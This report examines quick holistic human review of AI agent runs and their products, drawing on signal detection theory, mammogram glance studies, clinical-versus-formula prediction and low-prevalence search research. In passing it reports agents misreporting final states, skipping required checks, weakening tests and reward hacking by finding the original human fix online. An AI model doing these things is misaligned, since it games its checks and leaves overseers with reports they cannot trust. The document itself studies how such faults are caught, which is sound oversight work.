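# Brief human review of whole AI agent outputs: what it catches, what it misses, and how to schedule it

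## What brief holistic inspection is and how its value is measured

An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running commands or filling in web forms. An *agent run* is one attempt at a task, from the request to the final result. People who rely on agents have two broad ways to find out which runs went wrong. In a *structured check*, such as a test suite, checklist, rubric or automated grader, someone decides on the questions before seeing the run. In *brief holistic inspection*, a person looks quickly at a whole run or its finished product, without a list of questions, and forms an overall judgement. Both are ways to find a *fault*, which is anything in the run or its product that the person who asked for the work would object to if they understood it.

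Suppose a coding agent returns a change to a software library, and the change passes the library's tests. The agent's log has two hundred steps, and a person has ten minutes to decide whether to accept the change, or three seconds per step.

The tests run the changed code on inputs chosen in advance and compare the results with the expected ones. Behaviour that no test exercises goes unchecked. If the agent wrote some of the tests, they may also rest on the same wrong assumptions as the code. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem from industrial projects.

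A rubric is a list of written criteria, often with weights. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had one language model explore a project's code and write criteria under four headings: whether the edits are small and sufficient, whether they meet the request, whether they avoid cheating such as weakening a test, and whether the code would run as intended. A second model, given the final change but not the log, marked each criterion as met or not. The score was the weighted share of criteria met.

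An *AI reader* is a language model that reads runs or their products and reports or scores what it finds. It can read all two hundred steps. The AI readers in *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) score the end result, instruction following, avoidable mistakes such as looping, tool use, and how pleasant the agent was to work with. A run can pass its tests even though the agent took brittle shortcuts, skipped a required check or misreported the final state, and all of these are visible in the log.

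The person has none of these headings. They might read the request and the agent's closing message, skim the change, and then jump to the places in the log where something failed. They bring a sense of what the requester wanted, including the parts nobody wrote down. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a log can offer, though the reviewer was an AI agent. A coding agent was adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects and lets developers register their own conversion functions. At step 8 the agent wrote that its new code would still call those functions. The reviewer decided to check this, registered a function that always returns 999, and got 1 back. A person with ten minutes could notice the same remark and still run out of time for the experiment needed to establish the fault.

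### Three features that can come apart

Brief holistic inspection means reviewing a whole output quickly and without a fixed checklist. The reviews in most published studies have at most two of these three features, so it helps to know what review looks like when one is missing.

Holistic inspection that is not brief is close reading. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had experts read complete records of AI agents doing scientific research and note any failures they saw, without a checklist. The collection's 800 runs averaged 92 steps and came with code, data files and a report. The researchers judged it far too expensive to read them all by hand at that depth.

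Review can also be quick and cover the whole run but follow a form. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions about industrial equipment. Their reviewers judged complete runs and recorded whether a false or unsupported step had occurred, which of five kinds it was, and where in the run it occurred. A person who answered those questions in ten minutes would be reviewing the whole run briefly, but from a list. A form makes answers comparable across reviewers, but it leaves no place to record some faults. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts reviewed agents that used websites and answered whether the agent reached its goal, whether it did anything with unwanted side effects, and whether it went in circles. An agent that bought the right product from an obviously dishonest seller could pass on all three questions.

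A reviewer who reads only the agent's closing message and judges by feel works quickly and without a list, but doesn't see the whole output. The nearest measured case is in Zheng and Hsu (2026), *Grading the Grader*, where a reviewer read excerpts of at most 100 characters from an agent's data analysis. The verdicts from the excerpts matched those from the full transcripts in 136 of 153 cases, or 89%. That is high agreement for so little reading, but the reviewer only had to decide whether a number matched the known answer, which is a much narrower question than whether anything is wrong with a run. The reviewer could also see the automated grades while reading the excerpts, and gave the final verdicts as well.

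### The product and the record

A run's *artifact* is its finished product, such as a code change, a report or a filled shopping cart. Its *trajectory* is the full record of how the agent got there, which other writers call a transcript, trace or log. Luo and colleagues describe a trajectory as the user's request, followed by repeated rounds of an agent message, a tool call and the tool's output, and then a closing message. The agent's messages contain its intentions and claims, and the tool outputs show what happened, so a reader can compare the two. Readers usually see a coding artifact as a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. A *pull request* is a code change submitted for review before it joins the project.

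Whether a person inspects the final report or the record of the agent's work determines which faults they can catch. Fei and colleagues found many failures that leave no trace in the final report, such as a result that the agent's code does not produce, or a method it never ran, as one can see from the logs. But a report that no one could follow is obvious from its first page, and someone reading through the tool outputs may never get to the report.

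The trajectory contains more, but it takes longer to read and much of it is noise. When Luo and colleagues gave AI reviewers the diff and the project's code, the reviewers recovered 23.0% of a reference set of review comments. Adding the full trajectory raised this only to 25.9%, and it helped in just four of six set-ups. When they got the agent's messages without the tool calls and outputs, they recovered 29.0%, so even AI reviewers, which can handle long inputs far more easily than people can, did better with a selection.

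In this report, inspection takes place after the agent's run. Many agents also pause during a run to ask permission for a single action, such as deleting a folder. The person asked can still prevent damage, but sees only that step and has to guess where it leads. Someone inspecting the finished run can see how the steps added up, but it is too late to stop the deletion.

### Hits, false alarms and the reader's threshold

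Let a person inspect 1,000 runs, 50 of them faulty, with these results:

| | Reader flags the run | Reader passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 20 (hits) | 30 (misses) | 50 |
| Sound runs | 95 (false alarms) | 855 (correct rejections) | 950 |

*Prevalence* is the share of runs that contain a fault, here 5%. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty runs that the reader flags, here 20 of 50, or 40%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound runs that the reader flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Because sound runs far outnumber faulty ones, even a 10% false alarm rate means that only 20 of the 115 flagged runs, about one in six, contain a fault.

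The hit rate on its own says little about how good the reader is, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people perceive faint signals, separates two things that the hit rate mixes together. *Discriminability*, written d′, is how well the reader can tell faulty runs from sound ones. The *criterion*, written c, is how much evidence the reader wants before calling a run faulty. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of visual perception, gives the usual formulas:

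d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. It has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so researchers adjust such results slightly towards 50%. The reader in the table has a d′ of about 1.03 and a c of about 0.77. A d′ of zero means that a reader flags faulty and sound runs equally often, and a positive c means that the reader is reluctant to flag.

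If the same reader becomes more suspicious but no more perceptive, d′ stays at 1.03 while the false alarm rate rises, say to 20%. The hit rate then rises to about 57%, so the reader catches about 29 faults instead of 20 but raises 190 false alarms instead of 95. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with an unnecessary recheck. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that people shift their criterion in response to such payoffs.

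This is why a change in hit rate has to be interpreted together with the false alarm rate. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that when people watch for rare signals, a falling hit rate can mean that they have become less able to spot them, or only that they have become more reluctant to respond. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same distinction to people who oversee AI outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual accuracy figures hide changes in how much evidence people require when they work with AI advice.

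Two experiments with AI overseers show that a hit rate can mislead when it is read without the rate of false alarms. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five language models to accept or reject recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant appeared to have checked its work. The pooled hit rate stayed above 99% throughout, but the evidence against each error was always visible, which made the errors easier to catch. Meanwhile, one overseer's false rejections of correct work rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts of checking grew more detailed. *trajectory-judge* (2026) placed single faults in correct agent runs and showed an AI judge only the agent's final reply. For four of the six kinds of fault, this reply was identical to the one from the sound run, so the judge could not tell the two apart. It flagged 34% to 76%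 of these faulty runs and flagged the matching sound runs just as often.

That comparison was possible because it used *seeded faults*, known faults that somebody places among the items to test or prepare a reviewer. With ordinary runs, nobody knows in advance which 50 are faulty, and careful readers disagree, so a hit rate is only as reliable as the list of faults used to calculate it. Badave and colleagues had human reviewers and an AI judge assess the same 225 runs for false or unsupported steps. The humans flagged 68% of the runs and the judge flagged 79%, with only moderate agreement on which ones.

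### Added detections

Someone who already has tests needs to know both how many faults a reader catches and how many of those the tests missed. *Added detections* are the faults that inspection finds but the structured checks in use missed.

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty. If the tests flag 30 of the faulty runs and no sound ones, they leave 20 faulty runs undetected. A reader catches 20 of the 50, or 40%. If the reader's misses are independent of the tests' misses, the reader also catches 40% of the 20 faulty runs the tests missed, which is 8. The reader would catch fewer than 8 if the faults that tests miss are also hard for people to spot, and more if the reader notices what tests cannot cover.

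| The reader's misses and the tests' misses | Catches the tests had already flagged | Added detections | Faults still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly overlap | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| are independent | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| mostly complement each other | 4 | 16 | 4 |

The reader has the same hit rate in every row, and the number of added detections differs by a factor of eight.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) sets out the theory behind this. Each method has some probability of missing each fault. The share of faults that two methods both miss equals the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those probabilities, which is positive when the same faults are hard for both. In the example, the tests miss 40% of the faults and the reader misses 60%, so independence predicts that both will miss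 24%, or 12 faults. A covariance of +0.12 gives the 18 in the top row, and −0.16 gives the 4 in the bottom one. Repeating one method brings diminishing returns for the same reason, because the faults it missed the first time are probably the kind it is bad at finding.

The researchers illustrated the model with an experiment on two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight seeded faults. One group of students checked the code and another ran tests. In the second program, 94% of the testers missed a fault that only 15% of the code checkers missed, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another. By the researchers' calculation, one round of each method would leave 17.9% of that program's faults undetected, compared with 21.7% if the two methods missed faults independently and 25.3% for two rounds of code checking. In the first program, the combination would leave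 19.9% undetected, slightly more than the 19.4% expected under independence. The two methods can therefore offset each other's misses, but they don't always do so. The evidence covers only sixteen faults, and the code checkers were trained for a set task, so it applies to combining methods, not to quick reading without a checklist.

A reviewer who catches a modest share of the faults can therefore still be worth having. One who catches only 10 of the 50 faults, all among the 20 that the tests missed, adds 10 faults to what the tests found. One who catches 35, including all 30 that the tests flagged, adds only 5, and so is half as useful alongside these tests despite catching far more faults overall.

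Either pattern is plausible for a person with ten minutes. A rare combination of inputs that breaks the code will probably escape both the tests and a skimming reader. But tests may miss a change that solves the wrong problem, or a closing message that claims work the agent never did, when a reader would notice immediately. *Research Update*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that in a small sample of agent-written code, faults outside core functionality were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. This result is closer to independence.

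Not every flag counts as an added detection either. Raghavendra and colleagues took code changes that had passed their tests but scored low on the rubric, and had a language model sort the criteria they failed. The model judged 54% of those criteria useful. The rest included redundant criteria and ones more prescriptive than the task required. A human reader's extra flags need the same sorting, and reading takes time. At ten minutes each, reading the 970 runs that passed the tests would take about 162 hours, or about 20 hours for each of the 8 added detections in the independent case. Few teams will read them all, but they can read a *random sample*, chosen by chance, or a *targeted sample*, chosen for some feature of the runs, such as an error message or an unusual length.

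Inspection has two other uses that a count of added detections leaves out. It can reveal kinds of fault that nobody had thought to list. The experts recruited by Fei and colleagues began without a checklist and ended with 45 recurring patterns of failure. Inspection can also show whether the structured checks measure what they should. METR looked through runs that had passed their tests and found several in which the agent had come across the original human fix online. This is a case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task was for.

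## Experiments on first impressions and overall judgements

Reviewing an agent run for a few minutes can catch additional problems only if a quick look gives the reviewer some information about the whole. The cleanest measurements of this come from radiology. In Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, 23 breast specialists saw 200 mammograms (breast X-rays) for half a second each. A white shape then covered the image to stop further visual processing. The specialists rated each image from 0 (confidently normal) to 100 (confidently abnormal), with no time limit on the rating and no feedback.

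The researchers compared four kinds of image with images from women who stayed free of cancer. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader scores a randomly chosen abnormal image higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike a hit rate, the AUC doesn't depend on where the reader sets the threshold for flagging.

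For images with a visible cancer, the median AUC was 0.81. It was about 0.65 both for the healthy breast of women who had cancer in the other one and for images taken two years before a diagnosis that showed signs experts could see in hindsight. The strangest result is that the median was still 0.555 for images from two years before a diagnosis in which experts could see no sign at all, with 20 of the 23 readers scoring above 0.5. The effect is real but tiny. Given one of these images and one normal image, a typical reader would rank them correctly about 56 times in 100.

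The readers' scores did not depend on a tumour's size or its distance from the centre of the screen, so they don't seem to have relied on happening to glimpse it. In an earlier experiment that Brennan and colleagues describe, radiologists rated images better than chance but could not then mark where the abnormality was. They were probably responding to texture across the whole image. Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, collected glance ratings of 4,191 images from 13 readers. A computer model using 130 measures of brightness and texture could tell the quarter of images with the highest ratings from the quarter with the lowest, with an AUC of 0.79.

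### More time, less training

Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse or a first impression*, compared 16 radiologists who saw each image for half a second with 11 who could look for as long as they liked. The second group had a higher d′ but not a reliably higher AUC, so the researchers found no consistent benefit from the extra time.

The experiment does not show that careful reading adds nothing to a glance, because the researchers told the second group to go with their gut feeling and not to search the image. These radiologists took 5.5 seconds on average, whereas a routine screening examination takes more than two minutes in the clinic. The two groups also saw partly different images.

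Earlier experiments that Raat and colleagues cite give a better idea of what careful reading adds. Radiologists reached a d′ of 1.14 after seeing a mammogram for half a second and 1.9 when they could examine the images freely. At a false alarm rate of 10%, those scores correspond to catching about 44% and about 73% of the abnormal images. For chest X-rays, d′ rose from 1.0 after a fifth of a second to 2.5 with free viewing.

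Raat and colleagues also tested 23 undergraduates who had seen only a short presentation on mammograms and the common signs of abnormality. The students scored at chance whether they had half a second or unlimited time. Yet on average they rated the earlier images of women who later developed cancer as *more* normal than the healthy images, apparently because they were reacting to tissue density, which is visible without training and happened to be lower in those women's images.

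### Whether the glance adds anything, and how far to trust it

Two further experiments tested whether a glance adds anything to a careful reading or to an automated check. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans or machines*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) had 19 radiologists rate 60 cases twice, once from a half-second view and once under the usual conditions. The average AUC was 0.77 for the glance and 0.895 for the usual reading. Multiplying each radiologist's two scores together raised the AUC by about 3% on average and lowered it for only two of the 19.

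Among the cancer cases, the glance scores had almost no correlation with the careful ratings (0.01). The researchers took this as a sign that the two draw on separate information. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because noise in the glance scores pulls any correlation towards zero. The gain from combining the scores is better evidence, though it comes from only 60 cases. Among the healthy cases, a higher glance score went with a slightly higher careful rating, so first impressions may contribute to false alarms.

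The same team then added radiologists' glance scores to a deep-learning tool for detecting breast cancer. On 80 cases, the tool had an AUC of 0.79 alone and 0.88 with the average glance score of 53 radiologists, although the confidence intervals overlap widely. Few organisations could have 53 specialists review each case, but the researchers also tested one radiologist's scores at a time. The tool improved with 34 of the 53, and the average improvement across all 53 was about 3%.

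The averaging matters because one person's first impression of one image is unreliable. In Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 readers rated 160 images at a glance, then rated them again about seven weeks later. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, with an AUC for visible cancers of 0.73 in the first round and 0.72 in the second. But they did not single out the same images. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings of the same image always match and close to 0 when they match no better than ratings of different images. It was 0.31 between readers. The median between a reader's own two rounds was 0.52, and only 13 of the 39 readers reached 0.6, a common minimum for research. Yet when the researchers averaged all 39 readers' scores for each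 image, the two rounds agreed at 0.96. The images contain a stable signal, but any one reader picks it up only some of the time.

High scores also separated cancers from healthy images better than low scores did. The set contained 40 visible cancers, 40 healthy images, and 80 images from women whose cancer appeared at a later screening. On average, the 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal included 11 visible cancers and 2 healthy images, while the 20 rated least abnormal included 5 and 4. Counting the top 20 as flags gives a hit rate of 27.5% and a false alarm rate of 5%, for a d′ of about 1.05. But a reader who dismissed the bottom 20 would have dismissed 12.5% of the visible cancers and 10% of the healthy images.

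If the same holds for agent runs, a reviewer who has a bad feeling about a run has reason to look further, but learns very little from not having one. This is a problem because people commonly use brief inspection to accept a result when they glance at it and see nothing wrong.

### People against formulas

Besides an impression, a reviewer of an agent run usually has other evidence, such as test results, a rubric score, a count of error messages or the agent's own account of its work, and has to combine it all into a verdict. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* made this problem famous. It compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the information in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines it. Later writers often call statistical prediction "mechanical".

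Meehl's opponents objected that a rule cannot account for an individual's circumstances. Gordon Allport, another psychologist, argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so, because that chance depends entirely on the person's circumstances. Meehl treated this as an empirical question and compared how often rules and experts were right. In nearly all of the twenty or so studies he collected, the rule did at least as well as the expert.

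Later reviews mostly agree. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found a wider gap in hiring, where mechanical combination improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50% over holistic judgement, even when the judges knew the job and the organisation well.

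Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even a crude formula, such as one that gives every factor the same weight, predicts better than intuition when the inputs and the outcome are numbers. A formula that imitates the expert's own past judgements also predicts better than intuition. This makes sense if much of the expert's error is inconsistency, because a formula applies the same weights every time. People also use less of the information than they think. According to *The Flatland Fallacy*, they tend to judge from a handful of factors and give some of those too much or too little weight.

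The evidence from medicine is more mixed. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination compared to prognostic clinical prediction models* (2024) reviews 41 studies in which clinicians and statistical models predicted patients' outcomes. The clinicians did about as well as the models and sometimes better, though 39 of the studies had a high risk of bias. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and clinicians largely to different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A rule that misses fewer cases may therefore have a lower criterion and flag more people, without having better discriminability.

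*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (2020) points out that the question is how to combine information, and that a rule can use an interviewer's subjective score as one of its inputs. So this research doesn't show that human observations are worthless. The 2021 glance experiments used human impressions as inputs in this way. The radiologists supplied two impressions and the researchers multiplied the scores, so the radiologists never had to decide how much weight each impression deserved.

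A good rule needs past cases with known outcomes, or at least some agreement on which factors count. In *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment* (2026), about one in ten clinicians reported using a statistical method to reach a final assessment, while 80% relied on experience and judgement. A lack of validated, easy-to-use models may be part of the reason. A team with a new agent is in a similar position because it has no past runs with known faults. It could reasonably start by giving each factor equal weight.

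### Interviews and essays

Like someone inspecting a log, a person conducting an unstructured interview follows whatever seems interesting in a long stretch of unsorted material and forms an overall view. In medical school admissions, traditional interviews have a low reliability of about 0.42, and their scores correlate at only about 0.29 with the outcomes schools care about.

In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson asked students to predict other students' grades from background information, such as earlier grades, and in some cases from an interview as well. The interviews made the predictions worse. Earlier grades predict later ones well, and the interviewers diluted that information with impressions that had little bearing on grades. In one condition, the interviewees secretly chose their answers by a random rule, and the interviewers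 were just as confident in their impressions.

That last finding shows that a reader's sense of having understood something is poor evidence that they have. This should worry anyone who skims agent logs, because readers can easily build a coherent story from a log full of fluent explanations, whether or not the story is true. The experiment concerned forecasts about people, so it doesn't measure how often this happens with logs.

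Essay marking offers a more hopeful case. In analytic marking, an examiner gives separate marks for qualities such as argument and organisation. In holistic marking, the examiner gives one overall mark, and examiners differ in how strict they are. Comparative marking removes the strictness problem by asking for no mark at all. A judge reads two essays and picks the better one, different judges do the same with many other pairs, and a statistical model finds the quality scores that best explain their choices. In a common version, the probability that essay A beats essay B is

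P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two quality scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

Each choice is a holistic judgement, but the model combines choices from many judges. The same remedy raised agreement on mammograms from 0.52 to 0.96. The method suits agents that make several attempts at one task, since a reviewer can compare two results side by side. It is a poor fit for deciding whether to accept a single run, because the better of two code changes may still be broken. It also requires a lot of reading, as each essay has to appear in many comparisons before its score settles.

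### The broken leg

Meehl did allow for an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor broke a leg this morning. The formula has no term for broken legs, which are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it, so it is sensible to abandon the 90%. The override is safe because the fact is easy to confirm and practically settles the outcome, so we don't have to weigh it against the professor's age or taste in films.

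Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula treat too many cases as exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones.

These findings suggest the hypothesis that people weigh known cues poorly when they judge by overall impression, but are useful for noticing decisive facts that nobody put on the list. The first part is well supported in hiring and admissions, and less so in medicine. The second part rests more on argument than on experiment. The experts whose judgements Kuncel and colleagues analysed were free to notice such facts about the candidates, and they still predicted worse than the rules did. These facts may have been rare, or the experts may have noticed them but lost more through bad weighing than they gained, and their overall judgements alone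 don't show which.

The glance experiments come closer, since the researchers kept the impression separate from the careful rating, and the impression helped a little. But a vague sense of abnormality with no location is very different from knowing that someone has a broken leg, because the radiologists could not have named the fact behind their impression.

Noticing probably helps more with agent runs than with job candidates. An interviewer is guessing at years of future performance, much of which depends on luck. A reviewer of a finished run is looking for something that has already happened, and the log or the artifact often contains the proof. The shopping agent that bought from an obviously dishonest seller is a broken leg, because one look at the seller's page would settle the matter. METR's discovery that some agents had come across the original human fix online is another. But "the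 agent seemed careless" is the kind of general impression that interviewers form.

If the hypothesis is right, reviewers should write down the fact that bothers them and check it before letting it change the verdict. Without such a fact, the tests and rubric scores should keep the weight the team gave them in advance. This would curb the false exceptions that Dawes, Faust and Meehl complained of, but each flag would take some extra time. It would also lose some true hunches that reviewers can't put into words, and the mammogram results suggest that such hunches have some value. A team could keep them by recording a separate 0-to-100 rating and checking later whether it predicted anything. Recording facts and ratings separately from the final verdict would also be the most direct way to test the hypothesis.

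### From images to logs

A person can see a whole mammogram at once and register its overall texture in half a second, but they have to read a log piece by piece. At 250 words a minute, a person with ten minutes can read 2,500 words, or about twelve words for each step of a 200-step log. Their impression will come from the parts they happened to open.

The radiologists glanced at the entire image, so an abnormality spread across the breast could affect their first impression. A reviewer who starts with the agent's closing message gets an impression of only that message. Some faults leave the message unchanged, as in the *trajectory-judge* experiment, so even an expert could not detect them from it. A reviewer who forms a favourable view from the message may then interpret the rest of the log to fit that view. In their reliability study, Gandomkar and colleagues warn radiologists about this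 kind of anchoring when a case first appears normal.

Some artifacts are much closer to images. A chart, a web page or a slide can look wrong at once, and an experienced programmer may react to the shape of a diff that touches forty files for a one-line request. A glance at these artifacts probably provides some information, provided the reviewer has seen many sound and faulty examples. Reviewers without that experience may respond to polish or length, much as the undergraduates responded to density.

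However, good quick reviewers would be hard to pick by their credentials. Among the 19 radiologists in the 2021 study, those with more years of experience or more weekly reading hours were more accurate when they read carefully, but not when they only glanced. The correlation between accuracy in the two conditions was only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero in a group that small. A team that wants to rely on someone's first impressions of agent runs would have to measure their accuracy directly, for instance by seeding faults in some runs.

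The mammogram experiments were also easier than reviewing agent runs. Every reader knew which disease to look for, while an agent can make almost any kind of mistake. Abnormal images were also common. Raat and colleagues told their unlimited-time group that half the images came from women who had cancer or would develop it. Faults in agent runs may be rare, and people miss more faults when faults are rare.

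## Experiments on watching and searching for rare faults

Psychologists have studied how people detect rare things in two kinds of task, watching and searching. Someone watching a radar screen has to catch signals as they pass, at a pace they don't control, while someone searching an X-ray can keep looking until they are satisfied. Reading the log of a finished agent run is a search, because the reader can scroll back. The best-known findings about lapses of attention come from watching tasks, but people often apply them to any tedious checking job.

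### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory imitation of the job, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) review the research since then in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, and note that the curve describes group averages, which individual records rarely follow closely.

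The decline has two main explanations, and they suggest opposite cures. On the overload account, telling a rare signal from a nearly identical background is hard work, and people use up their mental resources faster than they can restore them. Harder tasks often produce steeper declines, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse, which supports this account. On the underload account, the task is so dull that attention drifts. People report more wandering thoughts as a watch goes on, and more varied or engaging tasks can improve their performance. One experiment found a decline under light and heavy mental load but not under moderate load. This would reconcile the two accounts, but the result has not always replicated.

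It is also unclear how much people's ability to tell targets from non-targets declines during a watch. Hemmerich and colleagues describe work attributing much of the drop in detections to a stricter criterion, meaning that people need more evidence before they report a target. Other analyses also find momentary lapses, and some find a real loss of that ability.

The vigilance decrement is a reasonable worry for someone who supervises an agent live, but it applies less well to inspecting finished runs. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts the fleeting signals in vigilance experiments with radiology screening images, which stay up until the reader moves on. People also do better on vigilance tasks when they control the pace, and rest breaks restore at least some of their performance. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading that found no loss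 of sensitivity over time, perhaps because the stakes were high. A reviewer who reads logs all afternoon may still get tired, but Mackworth's curve is a poor guide to how much they will miss.

### Factory inspectors

Industrial inspection is closer to checking an artifact, since the inspector usually has the object in hand. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* reports that inspectors typically make errors 20% to 30% of the time, and that misses are much more common than false alarms. Error rates fall to about one in a thousand only on very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much. The paper also cites a recommended limit of two hours for continuous inspection.

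They warn that automation can turn searching back into watching. If a machine finds the defects and a person only monitors the machine, the person has less to do and the vigilance problem may get worse. The same could happen to a reviewer whose main job is to confirm an automated grader's verdicts.

In See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors examined 140 nuclear weapons parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly better than the industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the good ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.42 and a c of about −0.33, so these inspectors were unusually ready to reject parts. A second inspection of the parts about which the first inspector felt unsure did not effectively improve accuracy.

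An overall hit rate can also hide large differences between faults. In preliminary results from *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect. See's review of earlier research found that no defect is caught by every inspector and that detection is unstable over time.

The inspectors in these studies were trained and had a list of defects, so the results apply more to structured checks than to holistic inspection. The recommended practices that See lists include searching for one defect at a time. A reviewer who looks for anything wrong with a run will probably miss more faults of any particular kind but cover more kinds.

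### The low-prevalence effect

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005, using an artificial baggage-screening task, that rarity causes misses in self-paced search too. Their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). A stricter criterion for reporting a target could lower the hit rate from 93% to 70% in this way without any loss of discriminability (d′). The same shift in criterion would lower a false alarm rate of 10% to about 1.3%.

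Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, distinguished two thresholds behind the prevalence effect. The quitting threshold is how long a person searches before deciding that no target is there. The decision criterion, from signal detection theory, is how much evidence the person needs to call an item a target. Both changed with prevalence in their experiment, but sensitivity (d′) did not.

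Both thresholds apply to someone reading agent logs. After forty sound runs in a row, a reviewer may quit earlier, opening fewer tool outputs in the next run. They may also apply a stricter criterion and decide that a strange result is probably harmless. Eye-tracking studies of baggage search have found both kinds of failure. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and are less likely to recognise a target they do look at.

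A stricter criterion can be reasonable when faults are rare. An odd detail is more likely to have an innocent explanation if one run in a hundred is faulty than if half are, so a reviewer trying to make as few errors as possible should require more evidence before calling a run faulty. But minimizing the number of errors treats a missed fault and an unnecessary recheck as equally bad, and they may not be.

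The one notable dissent, *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), attributed many of the misses to hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. But Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that other researchers could not replicate the result. The explanation seems to hold for some easy searches but not for difficult ones. It would also explain little about misses by a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a log before giving a verdict.

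The best summary of the evidence is the meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026). It pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 40% to 60% of trials had a target and one in which 1% to 30% did. People's criterion for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in discriminability was 0.13 standard deviations (interval −0.11 to 0.37), so it could easily be zero.

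The direction of the criterion shift is well established, but the estimate of its size may be unreliable. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The researchers also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their inclusion criteria. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, so the evidence is thin for faults much rarer than that.

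### Feedback and experience

The shift was almost one standard deviation larger in studies where people found out after every trial whether they had been right. This is probably because people learn from the feedback how rare the targets are, since nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect, but those results all came from one publication.

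People who inspect agent runs seldom learn promptly whether a run they accepted was faulty, so their criterion may shift less than it would in a laboratory with constant feedback. It could even shift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback and, as one category became rarer, counted more items as belonging to it. In one, people who saw fewer unethical research proposals began to classify more of the borderline ones as unethical. A reviewer who sees hardly any bad runs might start to flag trivial flaws. Reading a log involves both searching for something suspicious and deciding whether it counts as a fault, so it is hard to predict which way the reviewer's criterion would shift.

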